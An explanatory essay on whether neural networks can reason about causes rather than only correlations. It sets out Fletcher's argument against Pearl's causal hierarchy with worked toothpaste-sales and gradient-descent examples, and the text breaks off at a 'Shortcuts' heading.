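# Do neural networks reason only by correlation while humans reason about causes?

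## The argument and the people who make it

Artificial neural networks are the technology behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call AI. Critics often argue that these networks, however well they predict, use only correlations, whereas people reason about causes. Some of these critics object only to current systems and think better engineering could fix the problem. Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University with a background in neurophysiology, makes the much stronger claim that no computer will ever reason about causes.

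In *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, a 2021 essay for the science magazine Nautilus, Fletcher considers a rule about a shopper: "If Bob bought this toothpaste, then he will buy that toothbrush." The rule may predict Bob's shopping very well, but the toothpaste doesn't make him buy the toothbrush. He buys both because he wants clean teeth. The difference hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a great deal to a shop that hopes to sell more toothbrushes by giving every customer free toothpaste. If only the wish for clean teeth links the two purchases, the free toothpaste won't increase toothbrush sales, and nobody could learn that from the sales records alone.

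Two quantities are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other, whatever the reason for the link. A cause, in the ordinary sense, makes a difference to its effect, so someone who changes the cause can expect the effect to change too. Bob's wish for clean teeth is a confounder, a third factor that makes two others correlate by influencing both, without either causing the other. A speaker for the website Big Think gives an example in which age is the confounder. People with bigger hands tend to know more words, because adults have bigger hands and know more words than children. The speaker thinks deep learning (learning with neural networks of many layers) is fancier than correlation, but that "to a first approximation" correlation is what it does.

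### Networks, training and prompts

A neural network is a long formula that turns numbers into other numbers. Its smallest working part, a unit, multiplies each input by an adjustable number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The adjustable numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the weights. Large networks feed the outputs of many units into further units, layer after layer, and have billions of weights.

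Training sets the weights. A computer runs the formula on examples with known answers and, after each one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose x₁ is 1 when a shopping basket contains toothpaste and 0 when it doesn't, x₂ records the same for cat food, and the output is the estimated chance that the basket also contains a toothbrush. Training on a year of receipts will raise w₁, without anyone specifying that toothpaste matters, because toothpaste and toothbrushes tend to be bought together. It will leave w₂ near zero if cat food is unrelated to either. But a large w₁ doesn't show why toothpaste and toothbrushes go together, since it would be much the same if buying toothpaste really did make people buy toothbrushes.

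A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further on tasks and feedback. The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) describe the first stage in *Theory Is All You Need*. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number, so "The cat sat on the mat" might become 10, 123, 56, 21, 90, 78. The network takes in this sequence and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. When a user supplies text, called a prompt, the model continues it by picking a likely token, adding it to the end and repeating. The model's weights do not change as it does this.

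Felin and Holweg estimate that the latest language models, as of early 2024, were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 164,000 years to read without a break. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, so the models' training data is about 350,000 times larger. This gap is one of the first things people point to when they argue that human learning works on a different principle.

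### Five premises

Put as a chain of steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A neural network is an equation fitted to past data.
2. When it predicts wrongly, training repairs it by adding more correlations.
3. Correlations, however many, do not amount to causes.
4. People invent possible causes and test them by acting, even when they have little data.
5. The difference lies in the hardware and is permanent.

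Fletcher does not number his steps. The list is a reconstruction from several years of his books, essays and interviews, and most of it is easy to find in his own words.

Fletcher usually states premise 1 as the claim that computers think in equations. In the podcast interview *The Biggest Mistake We Made About Intelligence* (2026), with the former asset manager Jim O'Shaughnessy, he contrasts this with a brain that "thinks in actions", and adds that probability rests on what has worked in the past. The word "equation" has two meanings here. A trained network is an equation in the sense that it is a formula with fitted numbers, like the one for toothbrushes. In the Nautilus essay, Fletcher means a statement of equality, "A equals Z", which holds in both directions. Premise 1 requires only the first meaning. The second is part of the hardware argument in premise 5, and someone could accept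 either without the other.

Fletcher comes close to premise 2 but does not state it. In *Ohio State's Angus Fletcher*, an undated interview with Ohio State Alumni Magazine, he says that AI uses probability to come up with "complex algorithmic correlations", which describes what the machine produces but not how anyone corrects it. He also says that an AI working in volatile conditions makes synthetic data by random processes, and he blames this for hallucination (fluent but false output) and model collapse (the decay of models trained on other models' output). That remark concerns missing data and does not address what happens after an error.

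The argument still has to assume that each correction to a network during training only adds another correlation. Otherwise, a network could start as a bundle of correlations and, after enough corrections, contain a causal model, which is a description of what influences what that can be used to work out what would happen if someone intervened.

Fletcher is explicit about premise 3, saying that an if-then rule like the one about Bob "can look like causation but it's only correlation." His longer academic article, "Why Computers Will Never Read (or Write) Literature" (*Narrative*, 2021), makes the same distinction, that cause and effect carries a "why" and an if-then rule only a "that". Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins replied in the journal's January 2022 issue, which also carried Fletcher's rejoinder, "Why Computer AI Will Never Do What We Imagine It Can". The blog post *Can computers do narrative?*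 (2022) lists all three pieces.

Most of Fletcher's writing is about premise 4, the human half of the contrast. He calls this ability causal speculation, which means inventing possible causes and effects that go beyond the available data, in order to try them out in action. Bengsch (2024), reviewing Fletcher's 2023 book *Storythinking*, explains that logical deduction heads for one predictable outcome, while causal speculation keeps several possibilities open and involves asking "what if" questions that go beyond what anyone yet knows. In the Nautilus essay, Fletcher writes that causal reasoning can rest on "some data or no data—or even go against all data".

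Fletcher best explains why this should be beyond a machine in the Ohio State interview, where he distinguishes probabilities, which come from prior data, from possibilities, which are actions that nobody has attempted. No data exist about such an action, so a system that estimates everything from records has nothing to estimate from, but a person can still think of a way the action might work and try it. He therefore contrasts the machine's complex correlations with the simple theories of causation that a human can invent, which he considers "high-leverage" because they are simple. In the O'Shaughnessy interview, he imagines an American entrepreneur with the same attitude saying, "We have no data on it, so we got to try it."

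Fletcher draws the line between animal brains and computers, so "people" in premise 4 is narrower than his view. In the *Battlefield to Boardroom* episode of the podcast No Way Out, he credits crows with thinking in cause and effect, since a bird that uses a tool must expect that doing one thing will bring about another. He also told O'Shaughnessy that a lot of human intelligence is computational, called the visual cortex a "giant computer", and said that in a stable environment one might as well hand decisions over to a statistics machine.

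His evidence for premise 4 is mostly examples, along with his work with US Army Special Operations, where he says trials have validated the training he developed. Such trials can show that the training helps soldiers or students, but to support the premise they would have to give people and neural networks the same causal problem and compare the results, which they do not do. Bengsch makes a related complaint about *Storythinking*, saying that it remains a "thought exercise" and would benefit from more case studies.

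Premise 5 sets Fletcher apart. In the Ohio State interview, he speaks of AI's "permanent incompetence". He says that making AI neurosymbolic (combining networks with explicit logical rules), giving it world models (internal representations of a system's state and how it changes) or moving it to quantum computers won't help, because "there's a hardware limit to logic gates", the tiny circuits for AND, OR and NOT that make up a digital processor. In the introduction to *Primal Intelligence*, Fletcher (2025) traces human cleverness to a physical operation of the neuron that, he says, nobody can ever engineer from transistors. His reason is that neurons pass signals one way only and can therefore represent "A causes Z".

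Fletcher's argument in the Nautilus essay is not mystical. He regards brains as machines and does not appeal to souls, consciousness or free will. He also grants that some future "post-computer" technology might reason about causes, so he claims a permanent limit only for machines built from logic gates.

In the same essay, Fletcher predicts that no computer will ever write a short story. He argues that computers cannot reason about causes, so the best they can manage is "word soups" without coherent plots. The prediction was wrong. Felin and Holweg, who share much of his scepticism, described language models in 2024 as capable of "fluent and coherent text", and anyone with a chatbot can now get a short story with a coherent plot, whatever its quality. Either a coherent plot does not require causal reasoning, or computers can do some. Fletcher could keep premise 5 by accepting the first option,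 but then he could no longer use literature to prove it.

### Where Pearl, Marcus, and Felin and Holweg stand

Fletcher credits Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work led to Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilistic links between quantities), with proving that computers cannot reason causally, but Pearl's own position is different. In interview answers that the blogger William Briggs reproduces in *Judea Pearl Is Wrong On AI Identifying Causality*, Pearl describes the machine learning of the time as working "in diagnostic mode", labelling things and predicting how they will develop. He says associations are not enough to work out what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, and calls this "a mathematical fact, not opinion". In effect, he accepts premises 1 and 3. But he proposes equipping machines with causal models "if we want machines to reason about interventions", which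 makes sense only if premise 5 is false.

In his Nautilus essay, Fletcher replies that Pearl's causal calculus "works and is brilliant" but can never run on a computer's processor, because human brains have to perform some of its core functions. The way to settle this specific disagreement is to look at which steps of the calculus a human must carry out.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, has a broad set of complaints about machine reasoning, and causation is one of them. His conversation with the physicist Brian Greene for the World Science Festival, *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, is about what it would take to build a machine that reasons like a human, and why making models bigger won't be enough. He accepts premises 1 and 3 as criticisms of neural networks used on their own. He rejects premise 5, since he has long argued for neurosymbolic systems, which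 would run on ordinary computers. Fletcher expects these systems to fail for that reason.

Felin and Holweg come closest to Fletcher on premises 1, 3 and 4. They call AI's use of data "largely backward-looking and imitative", and argue that people form theories that go beyond the existing data (their main example is heavier-than-air flight) and then intervene in the world to produce new data. They are much more cautious on premise 5, calling theory-making "not easily replicable by machines and AI", which leaves open the possibility that machines could do it.

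### Three conclusions of different strength

People who sound as if they agree about neural networks and causes may thus be defending quite different claims:

- **Today's models** do not reason about causes, or do so badly.
- **No learner can discover causes from passive data alone**, passive data being records of what happened, collected without the learner choosing or changing anything.
- **No computer** can reason about causes, whatever its program and whatever its data.

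The claim about today's models is empirical, so tests on actual models can support it or count against it, but a verdict on one year's models does not carry over to the next year's. Sandusky (2024) gives a typical version in *Racing for Cause*, an article for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, writing that current AI systems "have trouble figuring out causation" and asking what they need to catch up. The claim usually rests on premises 1 to 3.

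The claim about passive data falls within Pearl's work and rests on premise 3. It concerns what a body of records can settle, so it applies to every kind of learner. A person who had only Bob's receipts, and no idea what toothpaste is for, would be as stuck as any network. Because of the word "alone", the claim doesn't cover learners who bring in assumptions about what can influence what, or who can act and watch the result. This makes it awkward support for the contrast between humans and machines. If people do better because they can intervene, their advantage comes from acting rather than from being made of neurons, and a machine that could act might share it.

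Only the claim about all computers needs premise 5. That claim is much easier to refute than the other two, since a single program that really reasons about causes on an ordinary computer would disprove it. Testing models can't establish it, because a later model could succeed no matter how many had failed.

If no computer can reason about causes, then today's models can't either. None of the three claims otherwise implies another, so evidence about one often has no bearing on another. If a language model wrongly says that free toothpaste will sell more of Bob's toothbrushes, that supports the claim about today's models but not Fletcher's argument about hardware. If it gives the right answer by working through the causes rather than repeating its training text, that is strong evidence against the claim about all computers. It doesn't count against the claim about passive data, because the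 model may have had more than passive data to go on. A proof that two rival accounts of Bob's motives would produce identical receipts would support the claim about passive data but have no bearing on the claim about all computers. And even if Fletcher's argument about neurons contains a mistake, today's models could still be bad at reasoning about causes for some other reason.

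## Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

The third of the five premises, that correlations never amount to causes, has had the most mathematical attention. Pearl gave it an exact form by sorting questions into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he explains the first two with the example of a shop that sells toothpaste.

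Level 1 is association, written P(y | x), which is the probability that Y has the value y given the observation that X has the value x. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a store can work out how much more likely by counting receipts.

Level 2 is intervention, written P(y | do(x)), the probability that Y equals y if someone sets X to x from outside. Pearl's example is doubling the price. Old receipts may include a period when the price was twice as high, but customers' circumstances were different then, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do if the shop doubled the price today.

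Level 3 is the counterfactual, written P(yₓ | x′, y′), which is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. An example is the question of what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his actual salary and that he left after two years. An experiment on other students can't settle this, because the question is about Joe, and nobody can go back and have him finish.

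Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations. The reverse doesn't hold, which is why Pearl treats the levels as a ladder.

### Equations that run one way

All three kinds of probability can come out of a single object, a structural causal model. This is a causal model in the form of a list of assignments such as

Y ← f(X, U)

The arrow means that the values of X and U determine the value of Y, not the other way round. U stands for outside factors that the model doesn't explain and describes only with probabilities.

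Pearl complains that scientists long had no way to write down the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain. Anyone can rearrange the equation mud = 2 × rain into rain = mud ÷ 2, which is correct arithmetic, but making mud does not bring rain. The assignment mud ← 2 × rain doesn't allow this rearrangement.

To work out the effect of an intervention, one replaces the assignment for the quantity being set with a constant and leaves the other assignments unchanged. Scraping up the mud replaces its assignment with mud ← 0, and the rain continues. Putting a roof over the field replaces the assignment for rain with rain ← 0, so the mud dries up.

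### The toothpaste sales in numbers

Fletcher gives no figures for his toothpaste rule, so suppose that half of a shop's customers want clean teeth. Of these, 80% buy toothpaste and 70% buy a toothbrush. Of the rest, 20% buy toothpaste and 10% buy a brush. Within each group the two purchases are independent, so knowing that a customer bought one doesn't help to predict the other. For 1,000 customers this gives:

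| | Both | Toothpaste only | Brush only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want clean teeth (500) | 280 | 120 | 70 | 30 |
| Don't much care (500) | 10 | 90 | 40 | 360 |
| All (1,000) | 290 | 210 | 110 | 390 |

The shop doesn't know who wants clean teeth, so it has only the bottom row. Of the 500 customers who bought toothpaste, 290 (58%) also bought a brush. Of the 500 who didn't, 110 (22%) bought a brush. A network fitted to the receipts would pick up this strong correlation.

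Now the shop puts a free tube of toothpaste in every basket. In the model, this replaces the assignment for toothpaste with the constant 1. The customers who want clean teeth still buy 350 brushes, a rate of 70%, and the others still buy 50, a rate of 10%. The total is 400, or 40%. If the shop takes toothpaste off the shelves instead, the rate is again 40%. The figure of 58% described people who chose toothpaste, most of whom wanted clean teeth. When everybody is given a tube, having one is no longer evidence that a customer wants clean teeth.

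That is the shared-motive model. A rival, the direct-cause model, leaves motives out. In this model, half of the customers buy toothpaste for no particular reason, and having toothpaste raises the chance of buying a brush from 22% to 58%. Both models produce the same bottom row, but the direct-cause model predicts that giving customers free toothpaste will raise brush buying to 58% and that taking toothpaste away will lower it to 22%.

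The models also give different answers about individuals. Suppose Ann bought both items. Would she have bought the brush if the shop had been out of toothpaste? The standard method for answering such questions has three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means using what Ann did to narrow down the outside factors in her case. Action means replacing the assignment for toothpaste with 0. Prediction means running the changed model with Ann's outside factors.

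In the shared-motive model, toothpaste doesn't appear in the assignment for brushes, so Ann would certainly have bought her brush even without toothpaste. In the direct-cause model, the answer depends on how that assignment works. Suppose each customer gets a random number U between 0 and 1, and customers with toothpaste buy a brush if U is below 0.58, while those without it buy one if U is below 0.22. Ann bought a brush, so her U was below 0.58, and the chance that it was also below 0.22 is 0.22 ÷ 0.58, or 38%. If customers without toothpaste instead buy a brush when U is above 0.78, 22% of them still buy one, so all receipts and experiments would show the same percentages, but Ann would certainly not have bought her brush without toothpaste.

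| | Shared motive | Direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| Brush buying among customers who chose toothpaste | 58% | 58% |
| Brush buying among customers who didn't | 22% | 22% |
| Brush buying if everyone gets toothpaste | 40% | 58% |
| Brush buying if nobody can get toothpaste | 40% | 22% |
| Chance that Ann would have bought her brush without toothpaste | 100% | 0% to 38% |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which picking the wrong model would kill people. In its invented population, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't, so the drug looks excellent. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it.

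The reason is that a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Nearly all of them also have high blood pressure, which leads doctors to prescribe the drug. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. At the counterfactual level, the doctors chose well, since only about 2% of the patients who died without taking the drug would have lived if they had taken it.

### What passive data cannot settle

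The toothpaste example illustrates a general problem, which more data of the same kind usually can't solve. Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that even complete knowledge of one level almost always leaves some questions at the next level open.

"Almost" here means that if someone drew a structural causal model at random, from any smooth spread of possibilities, the probability of drawing one in which a higher level follows entirely from a lower one would be zero. Such models do exist, but none of them let intervention follow entirely from association. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also states that, without assumptions, the pattern of observations never determines the results of all interventions.

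The proof for this step constructs a second model that produces the same observations as the original but responds differently to interventions. For any model in which some of the observed quantities depend on each other, the second model has a single hidden factor that sets all of them, and none influences another. Intervening on one quantity then no longer changes the others. If no observed quantity in the original depends on another, the second model adds an influence between them that doesn't show up in the observations.

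Neither a correlation nor the lack of one proves whether one thing causes another. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a treatment and recovery are uncorrelated, and half of all patients recover. Yet giving everyone the treatment would raise recovery to three quarters, because the treatment helps only a certain quarter of patients, and those patients ordinarily never get it.

Passive data can still limit the possible effects of an intervention. A free tube changes nothing for the 500 customers who bought toothpaste anyway, 290 of whom bought a brush. Of the other 500, all might buy brushes when given toothpaste, or none might. So the receipts alone show that if everyone were given toothpaste, between 29% and 79% would buy a brush. Both models' predictions fall inside that range, and more receipts would not narrow it.

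*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a short, fixed description is enough to answer every observational question, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. This gap remains even with infinite observational data. The systems were chosen to make the gap large, so they don't show how much information about interventions a typical network trained on prediction would lack.

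The hierarchy theorem is the nearest thing to the proof that Fletcher attributes to Pearl. It concerns which models fit which data, rather than computers. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that the hierarchy is unrelated to the usual ones in computer science, which rank problems by how much time or memory they take. More time or memory would not overcome the limit the theorem describes, which applies to brains as well as computers.

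*Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* points out that people are overconfident in reading their favourite causes into correlations, and that randomised experiments regularly surprise them. Premise 3 holds for people as much as for machines when the data are passively observed and the learner brings no assumptions.

### Assumptions, measurements and experiments

Scientists do draw causal conclusions from passive data. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule this out, but it means the conclusions must rest partly on something besides the data. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field's main frameworks, includes in its definition of the subject that working out the consequences of interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

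Suppose the shop surveys its customers and finds out who wants clean teeth, so that it now has the whole table. Among those who do, 70% buy a brush whether or not they buy toothpaste (280 of 400, and 70 of 100). Among the rest it is 10% either way. Write t for toothpaste, b for a brush and w for whether the customer wants clean teeth. If that wish is the only confounder, Pearl's formula for a measured confounder gives the effect of free toothpaste:

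P(b | do(t)) = Σ P(b | t, w) P(w) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

The sum adds the brush rates of toothpaste buyers in the two groups, weighting each rate by the group's share of all customers instead of its share of toothpaste buyers. The shop has learned, without running the giveaway, that free toothpaste would sell no extra brushes.

But that conclusion depends on the "if". In a habit model, people buy toothpaste on a whim, owning it makes 80% of them start to care about their teeth (against 20% of people without it), and caring makes them buy brushes. This model also fits every row of the table, but it predicts that free toothpaste will raise brush buying to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is 58%. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models, with causal chains running in opposite directions, to show that measuring more variables isn't enough on its own.

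Most people would reject the habit model because they know that customers usually care about their teeth before they reach the shelf. That is a good reason, but it relies on knowledge that isn't in the table. Pearl openly acknowledges how much can depend on such knowledge. In his own worked example of the formula, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions on which the answer depends.

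Weaker assumptions can also help. A common one is faithfulness, which is roughly that influences don't cancel out so exactly that they leave no correlation. With it, an algorithm can often use passive data to recover part of the causal diagram, the map of arrows showing what influences what. For instance, if two things are unrelated in general but become correlated among cases that share some result, that can be a sign that both influence the result. Faithfulness wouldn't help the shop, because the shared-motive model and the habit model lead to the same pattern of correlations.

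An experiment would test the shared-motive model. The shop could toss a coin for each customer, put free toothpaste in the basket on heads, and make sure the customer gets none on tails. Having toothpaste would then depend on the coin, not on the customer's wishes. If about 40% of customers buy a brush in both groups, the shared-motive model is right. If about 58% buy one with toothpaste and 22% without, having toothpaste makes people more likely to buy a brush, either directly or through habit. Internet companies routinely run such trials on their products, using software to randomize.

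Fletcher and Pearl disagree about whether a computer can run Pearl's causal calculus. Pearl describes an "inference engine" with three inputs: assumptions, a question and data. It turns the assumptions and the question into a formula, or stops and reports failure if the assumptions aren't sufficient. It then uses the data to calculate an answer and checks whether the data are compatible with the assumptions. Algorithms exist for all of these steps, but people have usually supplied the assumptions. Fletcher's objection therefore makes sense only as a claim that machines can't come up with good assumptions, which Pearl's mathematics doesn't settle.

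### Neural networks built as causal models

The same split between running a causal model and finding the right one appears when the causal model is itself made of neural networks. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, start from the well-known result that a large enough network can approximate any function. They show that a model built from such networks can represent any causal system, but that data about a system aren't always enough for the model to learn it.

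Their neural causal model is a structural causal model in which every assignment is a small neural network. Each network computes one quantity from the quantities that influence it, plus random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent the outside factors. To carry out an intervention, one replaces the relevant network with a constant, as in the toothpaste example. Xia and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model of the kind they consider, where each quantity has finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it on all three levels. So networks can represent interventions and counterfactuals, even though they contain only fitted numbers.

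They also prove that the hierarchy theorem still applies to neural causal models. Training such a model until it reproduces the observations perfectly does not guarantee that it will predict the effects of interventions correctly, because other weights reproduce the observations equally well but predict different effects, and nothing in the training favors the correct ones.

Xia and colleagues' remedy is to supply a causal diagram, which fixes which quantities feed into which network and which networks share a random number because of a hidden confounder. Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small corrections, sets the weights. They then train two copies. Both have to fit the data, but one is also trained to make the answer to the causal question as high as possible, and the other to make it as low as possible. If the copies agree on the answer, the data and the diagram together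 determine it. If they don't, the procedure reports failure.

Suppose someone ran this with perfect training on only the bottom row of the toothpaste table, using a diagram that allows both a direct influence and a hidden confounder. The two copies' estimates of brush buying under free toothpaste would diverge to 79% and 29%. With the whole table, and a diagram in which the wish for clean teeth comes first and is the only confounder, both estimates would converge to 40%.

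Xia and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from eight systems, and the results supported it. The diagram was enough to determine the effect in four of the systems but not in the others. The systems were tiny and the researchers supplied the diagrams, so the results are not evidence that chatbots reason about causes. Ordinary networks don't have a separate, replaceable part for each quantity in the world, and Xia and colleagues note that many kinds of network lack the full expressive power of theirs.

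It does count against premise 2 as a general truth about training. Here every correction to the weights reduces errors on passive data, yet the trained model can predict interventions correctly if the right assumptions were built into its structure.

### How Pearl's view has changed

In 2018 Pearl placed deep learning on the lowest level, "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". He argued that a system optimising any property of the observed data could not answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data". In *The Book of Why*, published the same year with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, he limited the claim to deep-learning systems that use only level 1 data and have no causal model, although people often quote the claim as a verdict on neural networks in general.

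Chatbots made the first of those conditions important. Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl for his first reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview for the American Statistical Association's magazine. Pearl replied, "I have had to reconsider my proof." He had not considered that the training text might itself contain causal information, which a program could pass on without seeing the underlying data. When Mackenzie asked whether AI was still stuck on the first level, Pearl said the old restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

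Pearl has changed his view of what the data are, but the mathematics is the same. A receipt is a level 1 record. A sentence such as "we gave away toothpaste for a month and sold no more brushes than usual" reports the result of an intervention, and a sentence about what would have happened otherwise is level 3 reasoning. A language model trained on millions of such sentences learns from more than passive records of sales or illnesses, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it can answer causal questions.

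Pearl had tried ChatGPT on an example from his book. A captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT first responded with remarks about the danger of shooting people. After some prompting, it answered that the other rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, which Pearl called an A+ answer. Pearl still didn't believe that it had a causal model. He expected that a problem with the same structure but about inoculations would need prompting from scratch. He was predicting how a 2023 chatbot would behave, and in the interview he reported no test of the prediction.

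In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. He rated this higher, at "level one and three-fourths", because the program trains on the results of interventions. It might learn that one chess move wins more often than another, he said, but without a causal model it could infer nothing about a third move it hadn't tried, or about the effect of combining two actions. Chess is an awkward example because chess programs constantly find good moves in new positions, although most of them have the rules built in, which gives them a causal model of the board.

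Pearl returned to the subject in January 2026 on Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026). He said that language models summarise "world models, authored by people like you and me" and do not discover those models from data. For instance, the information they receive about medical treatments has been interpreted by doctors who already have a model of the disease. Harris asked whether language models could be given the hospital data as well. Pearl answered that the ladder of causation would still be an obstacle, because correlations don't yield causes, and that scaling up can't overcome a mathematical limit.

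That is right for ordinary hospital records, for the reason the drug example above shows. It would not apply to the raw results of a randomised trial, which are level 2 data whether or not a doctor has written them up. Language models learn causes from other people's writing, but this separates them from humans less sharply than it may seem to, because humans also learn causes from others. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer, for example, have not studied the link themselves. Pearl had made the same point to Mackenzie in 2023, comparing the situation to learning from teachers who learned from books, though he thought people differ in being born with a causal template, which they keep updating.

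Pearl still does not share Fletcher's view about all computers. He told Harris that he sees no computational obstacle to machines that improve themselves and come to dominate humanity, a prospect he called horrifying. He had described to Mackenzie what such a machine would need to do in science: choose its own experiments, make a small change to its theory, and then test the changed theory. On whether a machine could make that kind of change, he said in 2023, "Not today. But I can envision how it can be done."

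## What a neural network does when a prediction fails

Pearl's mathematics limits what any learner can determine from passive data. Premise 2 is about the learner itself, that training corrects a wrong prediction by adding another correlation. Fletcher says something close to this in an abstract on the seminar site World Wide, where he writes that AI mixes and matches pieces of existing structures, "labeling which combos are associated with positive and negative results". If training literally worked this way, a network would be a growing list of labels. We can check that by working through the arithmetic of a single training step.

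### One correction, worked through

Take the smallest possible network, with one input x, one weight w and the prediction wx. Suppose that x is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1. The network predicts 2, which is 4 too low. A common measure of the error is half the squared difference:

E = ½(wx − 6)² = ½(2 − 6)² = 8

Gradient descent needs the slope of E, which is how fast the error would change if w rose slightly. Here the slope is (wx − 6) × x = −4 × 2 = −8. It is negative, so raising w reduces the error. The method moves w in that direction by the size of the slope times a small number, the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1:

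w ← 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8

The prediction is now 3.6. The next slope is (3.6 − 6) × 2 = −4.8, so w moves to 2.28 and the prediction to 4.56. Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap between w and 3, the value that gives the right answer. The formula is still wx, and after a thousand corrections it will still have one weight and one term.

In a network with several layers, an error also changes the intermediate quantities, or features, from which the later layers work. Let two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, feed a unit in the middle that computes h = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, and let the output be wh. (This leaves out the fixed function f.) Start with v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and w = 1, so that h is 2 and the prediction is again 2 instead of 6. The slope for each weight is the error times whatever multiplies that weight on the way to the output:

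- for w: −4 × h = −8
- for v₁: −4 × w × x₁ = −8
- for v₂: −4 × w × x₂ = −4

Three weights now change at once, so a smaller rate of 0.01 is safer. The update changes w and v₁ to 1.08 and v₂ to 0.04. The middle unit then computes 2.2, and the prediction rises to 2.376.

That unit ignored x₂ before the correction and now responds to it slightly. In a large network, thousands of other units may take h as an input, so one correction changes what all of them receive. The next example may change the same weights in the opposite direction, and the final values are a compromise between all the examples.

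Raising v₂ from 0 to 0.04 does amount to adding a correlation between x₂ and the answer, as a defender of premise 2 could point out. Gradient descent uses only errors on the data, so every correction exploits some statistical pattern. But the same corrections also rebuild features and shrink weights that no longer help, so the finished formula isn't necessarily a list of such patterns. Finding out what it computes requires examining the internal workings of a trained network.

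### Methods that do add terms

Some other statistical methods fit premise 2 much better. Stepwise regression starts with a short equation, tries each unused variable and adds the one that improves the fit most. In each round, boosting fits a small new model to the remaining errors and adds its output to the total, leaving the earlier models unchanged, so a hundred rounds produce a hundred small models. If the total so far is 2 and the answer is 6, the next small model is trained to predict the missing 4.

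The most famous case of patching comes from astronomy. Ptolemy, in the second century AD, described the planets as moving around the Earth on circles. One circle can't explain why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so he used an old device, the epicycle, which is a smaller circle whose centre travels along the larger one. In modern notation, a planet's position along one axis is

x(t) = R₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + R₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

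Each term is one circle with radius R, speed ω and starting angle φ. The sum works like a Fourier series, a sum of waves that can approximate practically any repeating motion with enough terms.

An essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter uses this history against neural networks. According to the essay, epicycles predicted planetary positions impressively for a thousand years, and Newton's law of gravitation was barely more accurate. Newton's advance was compression, since his single law covered the orbits, falling apples and the tides. The essay calls the transformer, the type of network behind language models, "even less principled than Ptolemy", who at least started from the belief that the heavens move in perfect circles.

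The comparison is right about flexibility. Enough circles will fit any regular orbit and a large enough network will fit almost any function, so a good fit doesn't show that either has captured the cause. But the comparison is wrong about how errors are corrected. A new epicycle adds a part that can only ever be a circle, whereas training keeps the same number of parts and changes what they respond to. The parts of a network also depend on each other. The best value of w in the example above depends on v₁ and v₂, while the best size for one wave in a Fourier series doesn't depend on which other waves are in the sum. This dependence makes networks hard to interpret, but it also means that training can find a compact solution that nobody supplied as a building block.

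### When one more variable helps

Even a method that adds correlations one at a time can get closer to the causal answer by doing so. In the toothpaste data, the best-fitting equation that uses only toothpaste (t, which is 1 for buyers and 0 for others) to predict the chance of buying a brush is

brush = 0.22 + 0.36t

With the wish for clean teeth (w, now standing for the wish and not a weight) included, it becomes

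brush = 0.10 + 0.60w + 0t

If the shared-motive model is right, giving away toothpaste does not increase toothbrush sales. The second equation then has the correct coefficient, and adding one more correlation was enough to correct the causal interpretation.

Adding a different variable to the equation can make the toothpaste coefficient misleading. Among the 500 customers who want clean teeth, buying toothpaste is unrelated to buying a brush. Suppose the till prints a voucher for anyone who buys either or both. The voucher goes to 470 people. Of these, 400 bought toothpaste, and 70% of them also bought a brush. The other 70 got a voucher without buying toothpaste, so they must all have bought a brush. An equation that includes the voucher therefore gives toothpaste a coefficient of −0.30, which wrongly suggests that buying toothpaste makes people less likely to buy a brush.

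| Customers | Variables in the equation | Coefficient on toothpaste |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Toothpaste | 0.36 |
| All 1,000 | Toothpaste and wanting clean teeth | 0 |
| The 500 who want clean teeth | Toothpaste | 0 |
| The 500 who want clean teeth | Toothpaste and voucher | −0.30 |

Adding the wish for clean teeth cuts the squared error of the predictions by 28%, and adding the voucher cuts it by 20%, so a procedure that uses only the error would accept either. The wish influences the purchases, whereas the purchases trigger the voucher, but the size of the error contains no information about this difference. The correct part of premise 2 is that corrections that reduce prediction error have no built-in tendency to move towards causes.

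### Shortcuts

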